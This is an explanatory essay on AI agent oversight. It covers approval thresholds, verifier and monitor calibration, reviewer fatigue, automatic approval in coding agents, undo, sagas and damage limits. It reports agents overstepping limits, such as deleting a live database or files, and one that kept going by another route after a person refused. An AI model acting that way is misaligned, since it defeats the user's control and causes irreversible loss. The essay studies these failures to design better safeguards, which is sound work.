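1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake)

If asking a person costs $2 and a mistake costs $20, the agent needs to be 90 percent sure that an action is right before running it without asking. If the mistake costs $10,000, it needs to be 99.98 percent sure. This calculation assumes that the person always gives the right answer, but people sometimes get it wrong.

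Language models don't follow this rule unprompted. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions to make, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, along with the accuracy that a simple statistical model had achieved on similar cases. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and handing the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini acted on half its predictions when the stated accuracy was about 53 percent, while four other models acted that often only when it was above 90 percent. Without the accuracy figure, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the conditions tested.

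Telling the small model Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake is four times as bad as asking raised the share of its decisions that minimised expected loss only from 62.0 to 63.9 percent. The share rose to 78.8 percent when the model could also reason at length first. After training on worked examples of the arithmetic, the model got essentially every decision right when given the accuracy figure, and about 84 percent right when it had to guess the figure. The multiplication is easy for a model to learn, but a good estimate of *p* is much harder to get. Records of how often similar actions went wrong are probably a better source for that estimate than the agent's own confidence.

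### Setting a threshold on a yes-or-no verifier

Many verifiers, including the critics that judge a single click, give a score that somebody has to turn into a decision. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, describe how to do this for a system that turns recurring computer tasks into programs. Before each step that changes something, the system asks a vision-language model whether the step should run now. The model answers yes or no, and the software reads off the probability that the model gave to each answer:

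*p*<sub>no</sub> = P(no) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

If *p*<sub>no</sub> reaches a threshold θ, the software blocks the step. A lower threshold catches more errors and also interrupts more good work.

To choose θ, the developer first runs the verifier in shadow mode, where it records scores but blocks nothing. The developer then takes the runs that ended successfully, treats every step in them as correct, and notes the highest score in each run. A threshold would have interrupted a run if the run's highest score reached it. The developer decides what share of successful runs may be interrupted and picks the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. With 100 successful runs and a limit of 5 percent, the threshold goes just above the sixth-highest of these scores.

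Suh and colleagues tested two models at a threshold of 0.78. To create errors, they started correct programs from unexpected states, which produced 24 steps that the verifier should have blocked.

| Model | Correct runs wrongly interrupted | Wrong steps let through |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | at most 8.4% | 17 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4–25.0% | 6 of 24 |

The same number means something different for each model, so a threshold that suits one can't simply be copied to another. Twenty-four steps are also too few to estimate catch rates precisely.

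Suh and colleagues calibrate on false alarms because they think a user who has automated a routine loses more from an interruption than from a missed error, as long as separate safeguards confirm irreversible actions such as payments. Without those safeguards, the user loses more from a missed error. If a missed error loses $10,000 and a false alarm costs $2, one missed error costs as much as 5,000 false alarms.

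### False alarms over a whole run

The 5 percent false-alarm rate in the invented example applies to each action. If a correct run contains 20 write actions and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent, so false alarms can interrupt most correct runs of that length.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, offer a way to limit false alarms over a whole run, even when nobody knows in advance how long it will be. Their method takes the scores of any existing verifier. After each step *t*, it estimates the ratio

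*M*<sub>t</sub> = P(scores so far, if the run will fail) ÷ P(scores so far, if the run will succeed)

A ratio of 8 means the scores so far are eight times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. The method raises an alarm the first time the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Both the ratio and the threshold come from finished runs whose outcomes are known. The method uses some of these runs to train a simple statistical model that estimates the ratio. It then takes the highest ratio reached by each successful run among the rest and sets the threshold so that few of these peaks exceed it, with a margin for the small sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting threshold flags no more than a share α of successful runs, counting a flag at any step. Setting both α and δ to 5 percent requires at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never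 raises an alarm.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and question answering. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they allowed false alarms on up to 40 percent of successful runs. The method caught 78 percent of the failing runs and flagged 31 percent of the successful ones. When they used the verifier's raw scores with the same nominal limit, they caught 84 percent of the failing runs but flagged 60 percent of the successful ones. Both false-alarm rates are high for an agent that somebody relies on, though in question answering a stopped run wastes only some computing.

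### Why a limit on false alarms doesn't limit harm

A verifier that never stops an action has no false alarms. The expected loss that remains after a check is *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, which doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate. In the test by Suh and colleagues, the model that interrupted fewer good runs also let through nearly three times as many wrong steps.

Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a developer can reverse E-valuator to limit missed failures instead, which is more useful when mistakes do serious harm. This requires many failed runs for calibration, and the worst failures are usually rare. A 5 percent miss rate also doesn't show whether the missed failures are typing errors or deleted databases. E-valuator scores each action only after the agent has taken it, which is too late to stop an email from being sent. Its guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the old ones, and a new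 model or a redesigned website can suddenly change that.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a decision rule that can limit harm more directly. An action may proceed only if its expected loss is below a limit and the actual loss is unlikely to exceed that limit. The second condition matters because a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $10, but a small business might accept only the certain loss. Both conditions depend on estimated probabilities, so the rule does not catch confident errors in those estimates.

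### What a confirmation request has to show

When the possible loss is large and the verifier can't settle the question, the software can ask a person. That person is also a verifier, with a catch rate, a false-alarm rate and a cost. How well the person verifies the action depends a lot on what the request contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the full invoice rows, which nobody could tell from the request. In the paper, instructions planted by an attacker cause the error, but an agent could easily make the same error without an attack.

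The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
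| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last design quotes the user's restriction word for word. It lists the tool, file and recipient from the software's records rather than the agent's description. One sentence then states the combined effect, which is that the action would send the auditor an attachment built from raw invoice rows. The reader can open the events behind that sentence.

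Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain. After adjustment, the last design did 7.9 percentage points better than the one before it, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People using the last design caught about 76 percent of the unsafe requests, the same share as the hypothetical verifier above, but they refused 14 percent of the harmless ones and took half a minute per request.

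For the printer paper, a checkable request would quote the instruction and give the goods, total and delivery address from the shop's own order summary. It would also show the office address from a second source, so that the customer could compare the two addresses. At PocketOS, a request containing only `volumeDelete` and an ID would have been nearly useless, because Crane needed to know that the volume held the live database and that the deletion would take effect at once. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from the action, and that irreversible actions should require stronger confirmation.

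Existing products often handle approval requests poorly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and traces 31 of them partly to uninformative requests. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the problem was that the user had switched to approving everything automatically.

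### Why people approve requests unread

Even a sensible policy produces many approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility classes and session guard to recorded agent runs. In 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or 1.57 times per run and on more than one in five of the agent's 8,761 calls. A crude rule of asking before every write action would have produced 1,895 requests, so the finer classification did not reduce the number of requests, at least on these benchmark tasks.

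Someone who supervises 100 such runs a day would get about 157 requests, all for harmless work. The replay doesn't measure how people would answer them or what the agents would have done after a refusal.

Other evidence suggests that people would soon stop reading approval requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. This rate does not by itself show that users aren't reading, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. A stronger sign is that the same product's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents to them.

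Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may do better on their own systems. Still, the result is far below the 45 percent that Hossain and colleagues measured with a similarly short description. Their volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous request while doing other work, which is closer to ordinary use.

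The rule for when a check is worthwhile treats the catch rate *s* as fixed, but a person's catch rate falls as requests pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 percent. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 percent when it sent only the riskiest 64 percent of actions. The pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, and the exact figures mean little, though Anthropic's test gives some reason to believe the direction of the effect. A needless request therefore takes up the reviewer's time and also makes them less likely to read the next request properly.

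### Automatic approval at Anthropic and OpenAI

The two companies now let a model answer most of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this works for its coding agent. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder run without review. Every other action goes through a quick filter that either allows or blocks it, and is tuned to lean towards blocking. If the filter blocks the action, the model reassesses it with step-by-step reasoning. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

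OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network. With the Auto-review feature, these limits stay the same, but a second agent judges requests to go beyond them instead of a person (OpenAI, *Auto-review* documentation). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. In four of those seven cases, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it had to stop for a person three times instead of 720.

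| System | Wrong actions in the test | Catch rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, quick filter alone | 52 real ones | 93.4% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, filter and reasoning | 52 real ones | 83% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, later version | 1,053 showings of planted commands | 89% | Not reported |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 90.3% | About 0.9% |

The Codex false-alarm figure is the share of requests that the reviewer denied although users had approved them, so some of those denials may have been correct. It also covers only requests to leave the sandbox, while Anthropic's figures come from 10,000 ordinary actions. The tests are too different to rank the systems by these figures.

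The first two rows show how much the choice of threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose again that 1 percent of actions are wrong and that a false alarm costs $2. Over 10,000 actions, the reasoning step removes about 800 false alarms, which saves $1,600, but lets through about ten more wrong actions. This is worthwhile only if a wrong action loses less than about $150. That is often true for a coding agent whose edits are reversible. For an agent that can delete live databases, the quick filter alone would be the better choice, despite the extra false alarms.

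The 83 percent catch rate rests on 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Misreading permission matters for honest mistakes in general, because an agent that oversteps is usually trying to do what the user wants.

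Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic approval. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The company announced in October 2026 that automatic approval would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but these figures cover only Claude Code and don't show how well the same method works for clicks on a shop's website.

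### How often to ask

An agent that often asks for approval can end up with less supervision than one that asks occasionally, because users switch the requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz et al. found that a sizeable minority of their colleagues had told Codex to allow every command beginning with `python`, which permits almost anything.

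There is also evidence for asking more often. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observe that most agents let the user check only at the end of a task, when an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. They calculated when a check would save more time than it takes, and tested that schedule with 48 people. Tasks took 13.5 percent less time than with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment measured time, but an early check matters even more if a later step can't be undone.

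In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these seven, compared with 53.9 percent for people who were asked about only ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven. Asking about every action evidently did no harm at this volume, but 18 requests in about ten minutes are unlikely to tire anyone.

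A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but they blocked only about 40 percent of the excess actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision until the agent asked, and then they approved two-thirds of the excess actions it asked about. Some of those were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but Yan notes that people weren't better protected just because they wrote the rules themselves.

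These results are compatible if what matters is how many requests a person gets and how much depends on each one. A person can read three requests a day, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with decisions larger than a single command. A reasonable arrangement is to let software approve or refuse low-stakes, reversible actions, have the user review the plan once, and ask again before any step that could cause a large, irrecoverable loss. Users seem to want something similar, since 14 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* would use automatic approval only for low-stakes tasks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

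The agent must also respect a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. When Claude Code blocks an action, it instructs the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and hands over to a person, or ends the run if no one is there. Likewise, if the user doesn't answer a request to approve an irreversible action on a live account, that should count as a refusal.

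## Undo, delay and limits on damage

A pre-action check makes an agent wait until a person or program has judged its next step. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GOEX* that in many cases the agent should instead act first and a person should then judge the result.

### The case for acting first

Patil and colleagues argue that an agent's result is often easier to review than its proposal, just as it is probably better to taste a cake than to check the recipe. Agents often propose code, and most people would have to study a script closely to learn what it will do to a spreadsheet. They can tell much faster whether the finished spreadsheet is right. Evidence since 2024 strengthens this argument. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a planted dangerous command, so asking for approval first can take up people's time and still give little protection.

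Letting an agent act before its actions are checked would be reckless without some way to contain mistakes. Patil and colleagues propose that the software running the agent should be able to undo what the agent did. Where it can't, the software should limit the damage, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. How much to allow depends on how much risk the user will accept. A user might accept a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse to let the agent deal with their bank.

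Patil and colleagues concede that sending an email can't really be undone, and that for something like an audit report it may be better to check the process than the result. They argue that results are easier to judge, but they ran no experiments to test this. The claim isn't always true, since people who reviewed finished computer-use runs missed real errors, such as the cheaper Porsche still visible in the search results.

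The GoEX software has two ways to undo a change to a database. In one, a language model writes a command to reverse the original. GoEX can first test both commands on a small invented database, because copying the real one would take too many resources. The change to the real database then takes effect as soon as the original command runs. In the other, GoEX makes the change inside a transaction and waits for the user to accept it before committing. This second method no longer acts first, because the change doesn't take effect for anyone else until the user accepts it.

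For web services, GoEX relies on reverse commands and keeps a table of which ones have worked. Patil and colleagues say this allows the model to be wrong at most once, but one mistake in a live account may be enough to lose the data. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

### Undo and retry in a cloud system

Later work has measured how much undo helps. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents that repairs failures in cloud services, where a bad repair can make an outage worse. Two agents detect and diagnose the failure with read-only access, a third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes them.

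Before a repair, STRATUS makes sure that no other agent can change the system, and records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS puts each change on a stack, together with what is needed to reverse it. Afterwards it calculates how bad the situation is:

severity = *w*<sub>1</sub> × alerts + *w*<sub>2</sub> × broken service agreements + *w*<sub>3</sub> × unhealthy machines

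The weights *w* are positive. If the severity is no higher than before the repair, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise it reverses them one by one, starting with the latest.

In one of the paper's examples, the severity starts at 15. The repair agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. The severity rises to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair, which brings the severity back to 15. In another example, the severity rises from 15 to 22 during the repair but ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the changes. The rule therefore permits repairs that temporarily make things worse. An undone repair leaves no trace in the states that the other agents see, but customers may well have noticed the outage.

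STRATUS rejects any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested three versions, all using GPT-4o, on 13 repair problems:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 s | $0.16 |
| Retry without undoing the failed attempt | 3 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
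| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 s | $0.88 |

Retrying was almost useless without undo, probably because each failed repair left more damage for the next one to fix. Thirteen problems is a small sample, though, and GPT-4o is an old model. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight cases it relied on restarting the failed components. That worked because restarting cleared the simulated faults, but many real faults persist after a restart. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, lists rollback of agents' actions among several recommended practices and notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

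The severity score also limits what STRATUS can detect. If a repair overwrote customer records without setting off an alert, the score would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the change. Chen and colleagues prove that the severity visible to other agents never rises above its starting level, but they assume that every undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time.

### When an undo erases newer work

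In most offices, several people change the same files. Suppose an agent puts the wrong van price into a shared document at 10:00, and a colleague adds new opening hours at 10:30. At 11:00 somebody notices the error and restores the copy saved just before the agent's edit. This corrects the price but also removes the new opening hours.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit, each on four small text files. All four files gave the same results.

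| What the colleague did after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Edit undone | Edit undone | Edit undone |
| Changed another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No undo, colleague's work kept | Edit undone, colleague's work kept |
| Changed the same line | Colleague's work lost | No undo, colleague's work kept | No undo, colleague's work kept |

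A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. Any difference between the agent's version and the current one must come from the colleague, so the program applies it to the saved copy. If the agent and the colleague changed the same line, the program can't determine the correct text and leaves the decision to a person.

The same problem can be harder to spot in Git, the version-control program. In one test, an agent recorded a change and a contributor then recorded another. The standard undo removes the latest change from the history, so it removed the contributor's change and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk.

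In the database program SQLite, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action deleted the row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so comparing it only with the saved state would have shown a perfect recovery. An undo also needs a check that everybody's later work is still there.

A narrower undo worked better. The test software restored the old value only if the row still contained what the agent had written, and it left later edits to other rows in place. SQLite's own rollback command couldn't undo the agent's change because the transaction had already ended.

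Waghmare and Sufi chose these situations to test particular claims about recovery, and the people and agents in them took turns writing. The results therefore show how an undo can fail, but not how often it does. Restoring an old backup causes the same loss on a larger scale, as PocketOS found.

### A trip that fails at the third booking

No database transaction can cover bookings with an airline, a hotel and a railway, because each company keeps its own records. The usual substitute is a saga, in which every step has a compensating step. If step *j* fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

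*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>j−1</sub>, then *C*<sub>j−1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

Here *T* is a step and *C* is its compensation. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents and illustrates it with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. The agent books, in order, the flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, the train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and the flight home.

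Suppose the agent has booked a $900 flight and a $480 hotel in Berlin, then finds that the train is sold out. The saga cancels the hotel first, for a fee of $120, and then the flight, for $150. The reverse order matters because the hotel booking depends on the flight. If the agent cancelled the flight first and then couldn't reach the hotel to cancel the room, the traveller would still have a room but no flight there.

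Even when compensation succeeds and the saga has worked as intended, the traveller is worse off than before the agent started, with no bookings and $270 less to spend. The same flight may cost more when the agent tries again, and the hotel may have given the room to somebody else. The traveller may also be short of money for new bookings until the refunds arrive.

Some of this loss is avoidable. The agent could have looked up train seats before booking anything, and it could have made the bookings that are free to cancel before the expensive ones. It also doesn't always need to cancel everything, since a bus to Cologne would save both the flight and the hotel. But it can't avoid the fee for a booking it has to cancel. Zhai and colleagues point out that no better planner can remove such a cost once the agent has acted, and only different tools or a different order of steps can reduce it.

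They also propose a rule for how far to go back when a user changes their mind partway through. The agent finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly reversed, and redoes the work from there. If the traveller now wants to visit Hamburg instead of Cologne, the agent can keep the flight to Berlin and the hotel there. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, this rule worked about as well as starting over and wasted about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

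Compensation also requires an accurate record of what the agent has already done, and language models are bad at keeping one. Chang and Geng asked several models to revise a plan for collecting wedding guests after an accident at 1:00 pm slowed traffic near the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had the driver leave for the airport shortly after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 in the original plan. An agent that loses track of a booking like this won't cancel it. SagaLLM therefore stores completed steps, and the information needed to reverse them, outside the model.

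That seems a sensible precaution, but Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM only on four planning puzzles and don't report how often its compensating steps succeed. Kang and colleagues tested a simplified safeguard based on those steps. It raised the average task score in seven of 18 combinations of model and business and lowered it in the other 11, though several of the differences were tiny. A compensating step can also fail, for example because the hotel's website is down, and the saga then needs more retries or a person to complete it.

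### Why a restart can pay twice

Much agent software saves checkpoints, copies of the agent's conversation and memory, so that the agent can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint brings back that conversation and memory, but it doesn't reverse what the agent has since done in other systems, such as a bank transfer.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The software restores a checkpoint from just before the transfer, so the agent has no memory of the payment and makes it again. Banks and other services guard against repeats by asking for a unique reference with each request and ignoring a second request with the same reference. An ordinary program sends the same reference when it retries, but a language model writes the request again from scratch and generates a new reference. The bank therefore treats the transfer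 as a new payment, and Bob gets $1,000 in total.

In tests with a simulated bank, this happened in all ten runs where the software restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten where it didn't. The paper is mainly about attackers who deliberately cause such crashes, but an accidental crash has the same effect. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that an action takes effect only once. Users had reported repeated emails with one framework and repeated charges with another.

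One proposal is to keep a record of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restart, another model would compare each new request with the record. If the agent had already made a requested payment, the software would return the bank's original response instead of paying again. The proposal comes without an implementation, but *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a working fix of the same general kind.

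An agent can also pay twice without a restart, if the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated business tasks, with and without such a loss. Two small Llama models completed 83.5 percent of the runs when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they finished correctly in 46.7 percent of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply trying again produced a duplicate in 53 percent of all runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, produced duplicates in 66 percent.

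What works depends on when the failure happens. For four of the tasks, the table gives the share of otherwise successful runs in which two newer models recovered.

| When the failure happens | Try again | Look first, then try again if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Halfway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

A read-only lookup helps most in the last case, because it can show that the payment has already gone through. It helps less when the change is half finished, since knowing the state of the system doesn't give the agent a way to repair it. All the recoveries in the middle row came from one of the four tasks.

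The best remedy was for the receiving services to recognise repeated requests. Sah and colleagues had the agent's software, rather than the model, create a reference for each request, based on the task and the request's contents. The newer models recovered in 33 percent of cases when only three of the 12 services recognised these references, and in 97 percent, with no duplicates, when all 12 did. The method treats two identical requests within a task as a mistake, so it would also block a second payment that the user wanted. It also prevents only repeats, so a payment to the wrong person would still go through once.

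### Delay as a way to make a late check early enough

The two ways to catch a mistake while somebody can still stop its effect are to speed up a late check and to delay the effect after the agent has finished its part.

Some mail programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks Send. A 30-second hold gives a fast automatic filter enough time to check the message, but not a verifier like VeriCUA, which takes about 100 seconds. If a colleague reviews outgoing messages once an hour, the hold has to be longer than an hour. That delay is acceptable for a newsletter, but a message saying that the sender is running ten minutes late would arrive too late to be useful.

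Recoverable deletion works the same way. A deleted file disappears from view, but the system waits a few days before erasing it, as Railway now does with deleted volumes. The file takes up storage in the meantime, so an agent that deletes old logs because the disk is full frees no space until the period ends. It is also awkward when a customer has asked a company to erase their personal data, because the data still exists.

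A shop can reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later, or a company can release its outgoing payments once a day after somebody has looked at the list. Stopping a held payment is easier than recovering a completed one, but suppliers wait longer and reserved money isn't available for anything else. In the printer paper example, a company could hold the order until the afternoon, but paper ordered after the shop's cut-off time might not arrive by Friday.

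If nobody responds, an approval request should stop the action, while a hold lets it proceed when the time is up. Holds therefore suit actions where mistakes are rare and tolerable and someone usually checks before the time is up, but not actions that nobody should take unchecked. A hold must also cover every route to the same effect. Railway's hold did not cover the route the agent used to delete the PocketOS database.

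### Permissions, spending limits and separate backups

Limits reduce the largest loss a mistake can cause, whether or not a verifier catches it.

The simplest limit is to withhold permissions that the task doesn't need. GoEX does this crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service. A request that mentions Slack, a workplace chat program, gives the agent access to the user's Slack account but not their bank account. This method is easy to understand, but a request to "tell Ana the meeting has moved" names no service. Once the agent has access to Slack, it can still write to the wrong person.

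A narrower approach limits the agent to particular operations. The token that the agent found at PocketOS had no such restriction. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a repair system for online services whose planning agent can propose only seven kinds of operation. Before anything runs, a small program checks each proposal's scope and whether it conflicts with other work. If the program rejects a proposal, it returns the rule that was broken, and the agent can make up to three attempts. The agent can still choose a permitted operation that doesn't solve the problem, and it can't fix a fault that needs any other kind of operation. Somebody also has to design and maintain the list of permitted operations.

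A spending limit has to cover a period as well as a single purchase. If two boxes of paper cost $40, a limit of $100 per order won't stop an agent from placing the same order ten times. A limit of $100 per day would block the third order. The bank or the payment service should enforce the limit, because an agent can misread or forget an instruction in its prompt. Limits can also stop a legitimate task partway through. With a daily limit of $1,000, the agent in the travel example could book the $900 flight but not the hotel.

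A speed limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time, which also delays any damage. If the agent that deleted 48,000 files had been limited to one deletion per second, someone who took ten seconds to stop it would have lost about ten files instead of thousands. But a legitimate clean-up of the same size would take more than 13 hours at that rate.

Backups are the last resort for recovering data, and they work only if the agent can't delete them too. They need a separate account whose password or token the agent is never given and can't find in files it can search. With one backup a day, a restore can lose up to a day of everybody's work. Somebody also has to practise restoring the data now and then, because an incomplete backup looks the same as a good one until someone tries to restore it.

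### Disclosure

Undo, compensation and backups can't take back information that an agent has given to the wrong person. Suppose an agent emails a customer's medical details to another customer. Restoring the agent's mailbox doesn't remove the recipient's copy, and a second message asking them to delete it works only if they choose to comply. A spending limit wouldn't stop the email, because sending one costs almost nothing. Backups may even slightly increase the risk, since the data can leak from every copy.

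Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo. It is one only if nobody has read the message.

Safeguards against disclosure have to work before anyone receives the information. A hold on outgoing messages gives a verifier time to read them. Permissions can separate reading from sending, so that an agent with access to medical records can't write to anyone outside the clinic, or can write only to addresses on an approved list. These limits barely hinder an agent that prepares internal reports. But an agent that answers patients' questions needs to both read records and send messages to patients. Each of its messages needs a check before it goes out, because an approved list of all patients doesn't stop the agent from sending one patient's results to another.
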